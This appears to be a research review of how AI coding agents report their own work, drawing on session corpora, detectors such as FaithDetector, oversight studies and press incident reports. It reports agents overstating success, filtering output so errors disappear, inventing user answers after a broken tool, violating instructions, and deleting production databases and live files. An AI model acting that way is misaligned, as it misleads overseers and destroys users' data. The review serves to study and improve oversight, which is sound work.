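In real coding sessions, users give agents vaguer tasks than experimenters do, and nobody knows in advance where the errors will be. Several teams have studied how agents report on their work in such sessions, mostly using the same collection of recordings.

### The SWE-chat corpus

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of coding agent sessions from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that records their sessions and links them to commits, the saved changes to the code. The April 2026 release has 5,851 sessions, 82.9% of them from Claude Code, and 355,942 tool calls. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, 68.8% of them from Claude Code.

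The main studies share much of their data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the April release of SWE-chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 5,785 of its 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. Yang and colleagues also sampled SWE-chat for their study of work reports, and found their examples of admitted errors by starting from 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labeled. Any agreement among these studies is therefore weaker support than it would be if each had used a separate set of sessions.

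SWE-chat also lacks some of the worst sessions. The recording tool publishes a session's log along with the developer's commits, so if someone throws away all of an agent's work, the log may never reach the collection. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues estimate that this average would fall to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and each deserved a zero.

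### How much of the work a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's last message in each session with the log of its tool calls. Their first measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

Their second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log someone could rebuild from the report. A language model reads only the report and lists the actions the report implies, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers compare the number of actions of each type with the log's and calculate an F1 score, which is 1 when the counts match exactly and lower when actions are missing or invented.

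Average omission was 0.906, so only about one action in eleven (9.4%) was included. Average recoverability was 0.202, or about a fifth of the log.

These figures are low mostly because the reports are much shorter than the logs. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, four claims can cover at most 4/59 of such a log, or 6.8%. A reader who correctly listed only four actions would get a recoverability score of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127. The actual median was 0.143, so the typical report did about as well as its length allowed.

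The comparison also sets only the agent's last message against a log of the whole session. The median Claude Code session in Tang and colleagues' data has five user messages, and the agent may have reported on its work after each one. Xu and colleagues' readers scored more than twice as well with all the reports as with only the latest one.

Omission also weights every action equally. In a session of 59 actions, a sentence admitting a bad deletion would lower omission by 1.7 percentage points, the same as a sentence about opening a file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that omission was 1.6 points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. That is about one extra unmentioned action in a typical session, and the measure can't show whether that action was a mistake. Developers also rewrite code for reasons other than errors.

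### Reports that follow the plan

An agent often states a plan before it starts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the agent's report resembles that plan more than it resembles what the agent did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads, edits, reads again and edits again, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, but only the edit appears in the log. The "repair index" for this session is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

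Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally lean toward the plan. They leaned toward it more as the agent's actions departed from it, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In sessions that followed the plan exactly, the median was negative, so those reports were closer to the log. If this pattern is real, a user who relies on the report is most likely to be misinformed when the agent has departed from its plan.

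Part of the pattern may arise because both measures use the log. If an agent only reads files, its log will differ from almost any plan that includes other steps, and from most reports. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report left 95% of the effect, but that doesn't correct for how varied the actions were. The index also compares only the types of action and their order, so a report can score as closer to the plan without containing a false statement.

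To find false statements, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify. They then coded 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on only 55. The model accepted 66 claims and the researchers accepted 36. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers did not. One report in the sample stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. Because of these disagreements, the researchers draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support.

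### False and unsupported claims

In Yang and colleagues' study, one researcher compared each of 435 reports with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but not merely because it hadn't been tested.

Of the 162 reports (37.24%) that failed this standard, 62 had one false or unsupported claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Allowing for chance variation in a sample of this size, the overall share is about 33% to 42%. The true share could be higher, since the total includes reports with some claims that the researchers couldn't settle.

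Like any check for false claims, this count misses mistakes that the report leaves out. Yang and colleagues note a related problem in training, where a model rewarded only for avoiding false claims may learn to report less.

For a closer look at what goes wrong, the researchers turned to the claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a challenge, and sorted 339 of them into four categories. (They later used the categories to build an automated checker, FaithDetector.)

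| Category | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A plugin passes a brief test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent assures the user that it will start without hanging. It hangs. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports "All clean" after a code check whose output shows only that the check ran. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording, although its tests hadn't isolated that component. |
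| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reports that a fix is in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed. |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

The "All clean" case shows that an agent that can't edit its trace can still affect what the trace contains through the commands it chooses. The agent's command kept only output lines containing the word "Checked". The trace recorded the call and its result correctly, but the filter would have removed any error messages before the result reached the trace.

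### Successful steps in the wrong place

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent was working on a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) that came from a contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

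The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing under a different branch name, but that didn't help. Only then did it find that it had been using the wrong repository. It connected to the contributor's copy, pushed the commit there and confirmed that the pull request now pointed to the new commit.

The tests and the first push had succeeded, so a search of the trace for failed commands could easily have missed the problem. Comparing the contributor's copy before and after would have revealed it, since nothing there had changed, but someone would have had to know to check that copy.

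In another case, an agent pushed a fix to a website or similar live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its output included the version number of an older build. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

Here the log contained the evidence against the report, and anyone could have found the error by comparing the two version identifiers. This supports the claim that logs make agents' own reports unnecessary for detecting mistakes. But the log doesn't show why the agent made the false claim. It may have overlooked the identifier or assumed that the new version would start soon.

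### When the records couldn't settle the claim

The four categories leave out 56 of the 395 admitted claims, about one in seven, because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

These cases should have been relatively easy because a user had identified the claim, the agent had admitted a problem with it, and the researchers knew what to look for. An investigator who starts with a full log and no complaint would probably have more trouble.

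The agents' admissions hadn't settled the 56 cases either, so these cases don't show that disclosure would make up for what the records lack. Better external records might have settled many of them, since the transcripts sometimes lacked code, images or information about the running program.

Dropping the 56 also limits the taxonomy's category shares to problems that left good records, so a type of error that leaves poor records could be more common than the table shows.

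### The cost of finding out later

Yang and colleagues found that after a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of agent response and tool time (median 5.57). The time excludes the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or checking the work.

An accurate first report would have saved only part of this effort. In the pull request case, the agent would still have had to push the changes to the right repository. But the user could have skipped the work of discovering that "Done" was wrong, and might not have relied on it in the meantime.

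The researchers also labeled 40.28% of user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. They didn't match the two groups by task, so some of the difference may reflect annoyance with broken software rather than with the false report.

### Why other estimates are so much lower

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026) also examined *SWE-chat* sessions and found severe "overselling" in only 1.8% of them. Overselling means giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. It is severe only if it has serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or is flagrant. Most of the ordinary overstatements in Yang and colleagues' count wouldn't qualify as severe. A language model made these judgments, and a second one reviewed the severe cases with instructions to be skeptical.

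Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, provide a check from outside SWE-chat. They compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests with the code changes. About 72% came from OpenAI Codex and fewer than 1% from Claude Code. Their program scored each description on three things:

- whether its length suited the amount of code changed
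- whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed
- whether its wording suited the type of task

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.24% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests whose descriptions matched the code poorly | 1.7% |

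In a test against human labels, Gong and colleagues' score identified only 54.8% of the clearly misleading descriptions. It also can't detect a false claim that tests passed, because a code change doesn't show whether anyone ran them.

The hand-labeled examples are more useful here than the overall rate. Of 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong, 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the code and 22.0% left out significant changes. So overstatement isn't limited to Claude Code or to the developers in SWE-chat. For the omitted changes, the diff is clearly a better record than the agent's account.

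### How users discovered the problems

Tang and colleagues studied a wider range of failures. They define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when a developer corrects the agent or objects to its work. A language model extracted candidate episodes from the sessions, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support. Each of the remaining 16,118 episodes took one or more of seven forms.

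| Form | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Violating an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate reporting of its own work | 22.58% |
| Faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or a technical problem | 11.56% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% |

In one example of inaccurate reporting, a developer asked an agent to check again whether task 211 was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it. The check might have led the agent to disclose the defect, but the developer had to find it by using the software.

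Developers also did most of the work of getting problems fixed. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. For malformed commands, self-correction rose to about 20%, probably because the shell displays such errors immediately. (The paper gives this as a share of all such episodes, but its totals only work if it means the resolved ones.)

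The 3% figure covers only episodes in which the developer objected at some point, so it is not the share of all mistakes that agents disclose. If an agent finds an error, tells the developer and fixes it satisfactorily, the developer may never object, and the error is then left out of the data. The data also exclude errors that developers never noticed or fixed by hand without objecting. None of these studies measures how often agents disclose the mistakes they make.

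Tang and colleagues also report that inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while misalignment per user turn fell overall. The growth wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools. Inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions, which became more common later in the period, and this shift may explain much of the rise.

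### Cause and intent

An incomplete log can also make a correct report look false. Tang and colleagues' second pass removed 13,778 candidate episodes. In about 4,900 of them, the first pass had flagged the agent for not doing something that it might have done outside the recorded chat. Anyone who treats a missing entry as proof that an action didn't happen risks the same error.

Even when an episode was genuine, its cause was often unclear. The cause of inaccurate self-reports was labeled "cannot determine" 48.17% of the time, compared with 26.85% across all episodes. The other labels are also uncertain, since two people who independently labeled a sample agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest adding snapshots of the project to the logs. Snapshots could show whether the database column existed when the agent reported on task 211, but not why the agent said everything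 worked.

One session in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows how hard it is to establish intent. A user ran a planning program in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. After each call, the agent's reasoning text named a specific choice the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved them in a file as the user's decisions.

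When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had been making them up. The tool results prove that the user hadn't answered, but they don't show whether the model mistook the empty results for real selections or invented answers despite evidence that there were none. The reasoning text doesn't show which happened, because it contained the same false statements as the file. The admission doesn't either, since the agent could have written it just by rereading the sixteen empty results.

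## Whether people and programs find the mistake in the log

A log entry about a mistake helps the user only if somebody finds it while there is still time to act. In the invented run, the trace records that the agent deleted real customers' accounts along with the test accounts. If the company keeps backups for one month and nobody reads the trace for two months, the company can still use the entry to explain the loss but may no longer be able to undo it.

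### How developers check an agent's work

Developers who use coding agents rarely follow the log while the agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning text during a run, and those who watched the log or the reasoning only skimmed it. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. There is no such sign when an agent deletes the wrong rows in a second and gets a success message.

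The developers did most of their checking after the run and relied on shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed the plan they agreed with it. This may be least reliable when the agent has departed from the plan, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports then lean toward the plan. Other developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

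Some developers were stricter. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how that code worked. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed by taking shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Participants also generally gave agents small tasks, which made it more reasonable to skip the log.

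### People reading traces

People can look at a trace and still miss the error in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to work with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its trace describes each action in text and includes screenshots. Participants could also watch the browser, change the agent's plan or take over.

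One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Magentic-UI's trace includes the agent's own descriptions of its actions, so reading it is partly like reading a report from the agent.

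Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter summaries of it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could always open the full trace beside the summary.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% |
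| Citation | A short explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One thought it was logical for the agent to start with the website and its directory of people. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain one misreading. The steps in the invented run also look sensible, since the agent deletes the test accounts, restores some rows and reports.

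### Errors that give no warning

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people find an error when nothing draws attention to it. The 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions, and in some tasks the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automated checks. The participants reviewed code rather than logs, but their problem was similar to that of someone who opens a log without a complaint to investigate.

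Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. They also varied with skill, as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average and the others 5.8, though part of the extra time may have gone into the repair.

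In other tasks, where the automated checks failed and a comment explained the defect, participants readily identified the faulty code. The comment did roughly what a good disclosure would do, since it showed that there was a problem and what it was.

A visible failure may also make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the contrast is tentative. If the difference is real, an agent that admits one error could help its user find another it hasn't admitted, but only for a short time.

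### Programs that look for the faulty step

An operator can also have a language model read the trace. One version of this task, which researchers call failure attribution, is to find the step in a failed run's trace that introduced the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a trace may have dozens or even hundreds of steps, with the failure caused by a single early decision. A powerful model is expensive to use as the judge and can be unreliable on long traces.

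An earlier benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes three methods that the benchmark's creators tried for finding the mistake. A model read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the section it was searching. Even the leading models of the time rarely identified the right step.

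Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of run. RootSE consists of coding sessions, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) focuses on long runs. *DeFA* (2026) uses 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When that includes single agents as well as groups. It scores whether a method names the exact step, or comes within one or three steps of it, and whether it identifies the type of failure. Some runs have more than one acceptable answer because people can disagree about which step was decisive.

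Current models tend to get close to the step where the mistake happened but miss the exact one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, those figures were 26.8% and 45.8%. Two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1% of these runs. The longest traces were the hardest. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the six, so the newest models may do better.

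An answer within three steps of the mistake can still save a lot of reading. In a trace of 100 steps, a random guess would come that close about 7% of the time. If a model comes that close half the time, an investigator could start with seven steps instead of 100. But in the other half of cases, those seven steps wouldn't contain the mistake, and the investigator wouldn't know in advance which cases those were.

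These tests also start from runs that are known to have failed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that detecting a failure is easier than locating it, but an operator still has to detect it first. In the invented run, the operator might never try to locate the mistake, because a check that all 200 test accounts are gone would pass.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, a method that gives the judge more information. A model writes conditions that a correct run should meet. The system checks each condition at every step, then passes the violations and their step numbers to the judge. For the customer table, one condition might be that the delete command removes exactly 200 rows, and a violation would show the judge where the error is. The conditions act as an authorization set written by a model, so their quality depends on how well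 the model understands what the user wanted.

An agent's disclosure could make this search much shorter. If the agent wrote "that deleted 30 rows too many" right after the delete command, the message's position in the trace would show where to look.

### FaithDetector: checking the report against the log

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find false or unsupported claims in work reports. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the complete report and the conversation and tool records from before the report, but not any later objection from the user or admission by the agent. It works in three steps.

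1. It identifies the claims in the report that someone could check.
2. It compares each claim with the records, looking for the kinds of problem that the researchers had found in real sessions, such as overstated success and results credited to the wrong version of a program.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and supplies the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

The baseline was the same model, given the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The researchers compared both with their own annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

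| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines the share of one kind of claim that a method finds with the share of its labels for that kind that are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49) is unlikely to be due to chance.

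In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

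The researchers' annotations, and their matching of alarms to claims, may share errors with the detector, and the score leaves out claims that the records couldn't settle. Still, the detector did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to judge claims, which accepted many claims that they rejected. The two studies used different claims and procedures, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the gap.

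FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so it has nothing to examine if there is no report or if the report omits the error. It could correctly label "removed the 200 test accounts" faithful even if the agent had also deleted two real customers' accounts. If the report had claimed that the agent removed *only* test accounts, the trace would have contradicted it. An error is therefore harder for this kind of checker to catch when a cautious report omits it than when a careless one denies it.

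### What disclosure adds to an imperfect checker

An invented example shows how much disclosures could add when a program already checks every run. Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs contain an error. The program finds 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 940 clean runs. Somebody then has 95 alarms to investigate, of which 48 are real errors and 47 are false alarms. The program misses the other 12 errors.

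Now suppose agents disclose 20% of their errors, or 12 in total, and never admit to an error they didn't make. If disclosure is independent of whether the checker finds an error, agents will disclose 20% of the 12 errors the checker missed, or 2.4 on average. That leaves 9.6 errors undetected. An operator could get the same result without disclosure by improving the checker to find 84% of errors instead of 80%.

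The result changes if disclosures tend to concern certain kinds of error.

| Which errors the agents disclose | Disclosed errors that the checker had found | Disclosed errors that the checker had missed | Errors still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only ones the checker found | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Mainly ones the checker found | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Independent of the checker | 9.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Mainly ones the checker missed | 3 | 9 | 3 |
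| Only ones the checker missed | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The agents disclose 12 errors in every row, but those disclosures can reveal all of the otherwise unknown errors or none of them. To know how much disclosure helps, an operator has to measure how many of the disclosed errors would otherwise be unknown, as well as the disclosure rate.

Disclosing an error that the checker has already found can still be useful, because it shows which of the 95 alarms are real. Disclosure matters more if people dismiss true alarms. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of the 48 true alarms, 36 errors would remain unknown. Independent disclosures would reduce that to 28.8, revealing 7.2 errors, compared with 2.4 if reviewers dismissed no true alarms.

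Agents admitted a conspicuous failure in the browser test and often recognized a hidden one in the planted-file trials, so there is some reason to expect either kind of overlap. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* that trained self-reports and outside monitors caught different cases.

### Linking each claim to the log

A report is easier to check if each claim links to the log entries that support it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds these links from a recorded session. The system keeps the original trace entries, groups them into pieces of evidence and stages of work, and connects claims to the actions, files and checks behind them. In the paper's data-analysis and coding examples, the resulting graph also shows repair steps, which an agent's report would leave out if the agent fixed a mistake without mentioning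 it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the claim "I edited the file" can link to the edit, but "all tests pass" has to link to the action that verified it. In their sessions, 32% of claims were about outcomes like this. They suggest marking an outcome claim when the log contains no action that verified it, which would have exposed the false report of passing tests in their sample.

Yang and colleagues propose that agents include more of this information in their reports. An agent claiming success would state which version the claim covers, how it checked, which record supports the claim and what remains unchecked. For the plugin that hung when the user started it, the agent would have reported that a test with a stand-in program succeeded and that it hadn't tested startup in the real one. The researchers haven't tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions.

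Links from claims to log entries can't reveal an error that the agent's report omits. Software could also list the log entries that no claim mentions. A complete list would be too long to help much, since reports mention so few of the logged actions, but a list of only the unmentioned high-risk commands could be short enough to read. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced changes to a project's history, or about one for every five sessions. The pattern would have to include database deletions to catch the error in the customer table.

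Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a related design that added a list of requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's trace, linking each item to the relevant text or screenshots. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Two answers in each set were wrong. The counts of wrong answers recognized are calculated from the study's averages.

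| Result | Ordinary trace | Trace with links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The links didn't help participants find more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants accepted more right answers, two of which had been rejected with the ordinary trace. With the links, participants recognized wrong answers somewhat faster but were also more confident when they accepted one. With only 12 participants, the differences in accuracy and speed could easily be due to chance, and even the rise in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from no effect. Participants could also redo the task themselves in the browser,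 which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

The check marks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green mark if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A reader who followed the link could find the agent's statement and take it as confirmation. Linking to the tool's result instead would avoid that problem. In the invented run, a link from "removed the 200 test accounts" to "230 rows deleted" would put the two numbers side by side, although the reader would still have to notice that they differ.

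## Incident reports: how mistakes came to light

In most of the agent mistakes that reached the press in 2025 and 2026, people noticed the damage, such as an empty company database or missing family photos, without searching a log. These cases are poor evidence about small errors, but they show what each record contributed once people investigated. For each case, it helps to know who noticed first, which record established what the agent had done, what the agent's own account added, and where that account was wrong or impossible to check.

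### PocketOS: a confession on request

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production (live) database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect a car.

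The agent did this with one request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made the agent's confession famous in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). He writes that the agent wrote it when asked to explain itself. Somebody at PocketOS must therefore have known about the deletion before the agent confessed, so the confession didn't bring it to light.

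Railway could confirm the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the delete request came with a valid access token for everything in the account. Railway's software therefore carried it out, as it would have for a deployment script. The request alone doesn't show why the agent sent it, or even that an agent did.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces much of the confession. Its claims differ in how easily someone could check them. ("Staging" is a copy of a system that developers use for testing.)

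| Claim in the confession | Record that could confirm or refute it |
| --- | --- |
| The user never asked for a deletion | The conversation |
| The agent didn't read Railway's documentation first | The trace |
| It didn't check whether staging and production shared the volume | The trace |
| It was trying to fix a credential mismatch | The trace could make this likely, if the deletion followed a login problem |
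| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | None, unless the software stored reasoning text from that moment |

The agent's claim that it guessed is the hardest to check, but it could help PocketOS prevent a repeat. A clearer label might have stopped the agent if it took the volume for a staging volume, but might have made no difference if it never considered the question. The agent gave this explanation only afterwards, when asked. Abdelwahab is also interpreting when he writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem, because a delete request doesn't show the agent's reasoning.

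The agent also said it had broken a rule that it quoted from its instructions. That rule prohibits destructive commands in Git, a version-control system, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a database volume isn't a Git command. The agent reasonably extended the rule by analogy, but a reader who took the confession literally would think that PocketOS had a rule against deleting the volume.

Press accounts disagree about what caused the deletion. In Crane's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging and decided on its own to delete a volume. Business Today reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which is hard to reconcile with the confession in the same article. According to a summary marked as AI-generated in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the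 agent misinterpreted a routine task. The agent's session contains the user's instruction, so its full context would settle the disagreement better than any of the three accounts.

The extent of the loss was also unclear at first, and neither the confession nor the customer's view of the system reliably showed what PocketOS could recover. Crane wrote that the backups were gone, and they looked unavailable on Railway's dashboard. But Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and it later recovered all the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD summary. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also changed its software so that such deletions take effect only after 48 hours.

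Railway could help because the agent had deleted a whole storage volume, which Railway manages. It has less information about what happens inside a customer's database. *Data Integrity Incident* discusses another customer's loss, which may not have involved an agent. Railway reported that the database wrote 497 blocks of data to disk at 04:09, compared with 6 to 22 at surrounding times. By 04:24, programs were failing because tables were missing. Railway concluded that a connected program had changed the data. Its records gave an approximate time for the loss, but it had no log of individual database commands to show which one had caused it.

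Recovery also depends on where the deletion happens. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. A reply said the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume.

### Agents that reported the damage first

Abdelwahab claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, while people stop and ask for help. But in at least two reported cases, an agent seems to have stopped and told the user.

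In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analyzing historical stock-option data. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent had to clear out an old test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the computer. The cleanup followed them into the live files.

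An agent deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The other 48,218 were live files, which it deleted in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent then told the developer, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The disclosure was probably unprompted, since that wording would make little sense if the developer had already asked about the loss.

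It came too late to prevent the deletion, but it could still have limited further damage. Recovery software can often restore deleted files until new data overwrites them, and a developer who doesn't know about the loss may keep writing to the disk. TechRadar mentions that other Reddit users suggested trying such software, but it doesn't mention a successful recovery.

Outside records could have revealed this loss too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of filenames whose stored contents were gone. The developer's instruction to leave the live files alone also showed that the deletion was a mistake. The agent's message mainly let the developer find out sooner.

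The other case involved Claude Cowork, an agent that can work with files on a user's computer. In February 2026, Nick Davidov asked it to organize his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent admits the mistake, names the delete command and the folder, and explains that the script had treated the folder as a separate, empty one. If the agent had listed the folder's contents beforehand, the trace would show whether it had any grounds for that assumption.

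Davidov couldn't find the photos in the computer's trash or in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple's support staff then told him he could restore an earlier backup. Many services keep old versions for only a limited time, so recovery can depend on a prompt warning.

Both reports depend on what the users chose to publish. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files has since disappeared. A screenshot that starts with an admission may also leave out a question that came before it.

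The evidence is weaker in the case of a database that Claude Opus 5 reset in July 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes an agent repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The agent ran a command that uses a disposable "shadow" database but gave it the address of the live one, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. A trace would contain the command, but the command's name suggests a harmless comparison, so a reader would have to recognize the address as the live database's to see the mistake.

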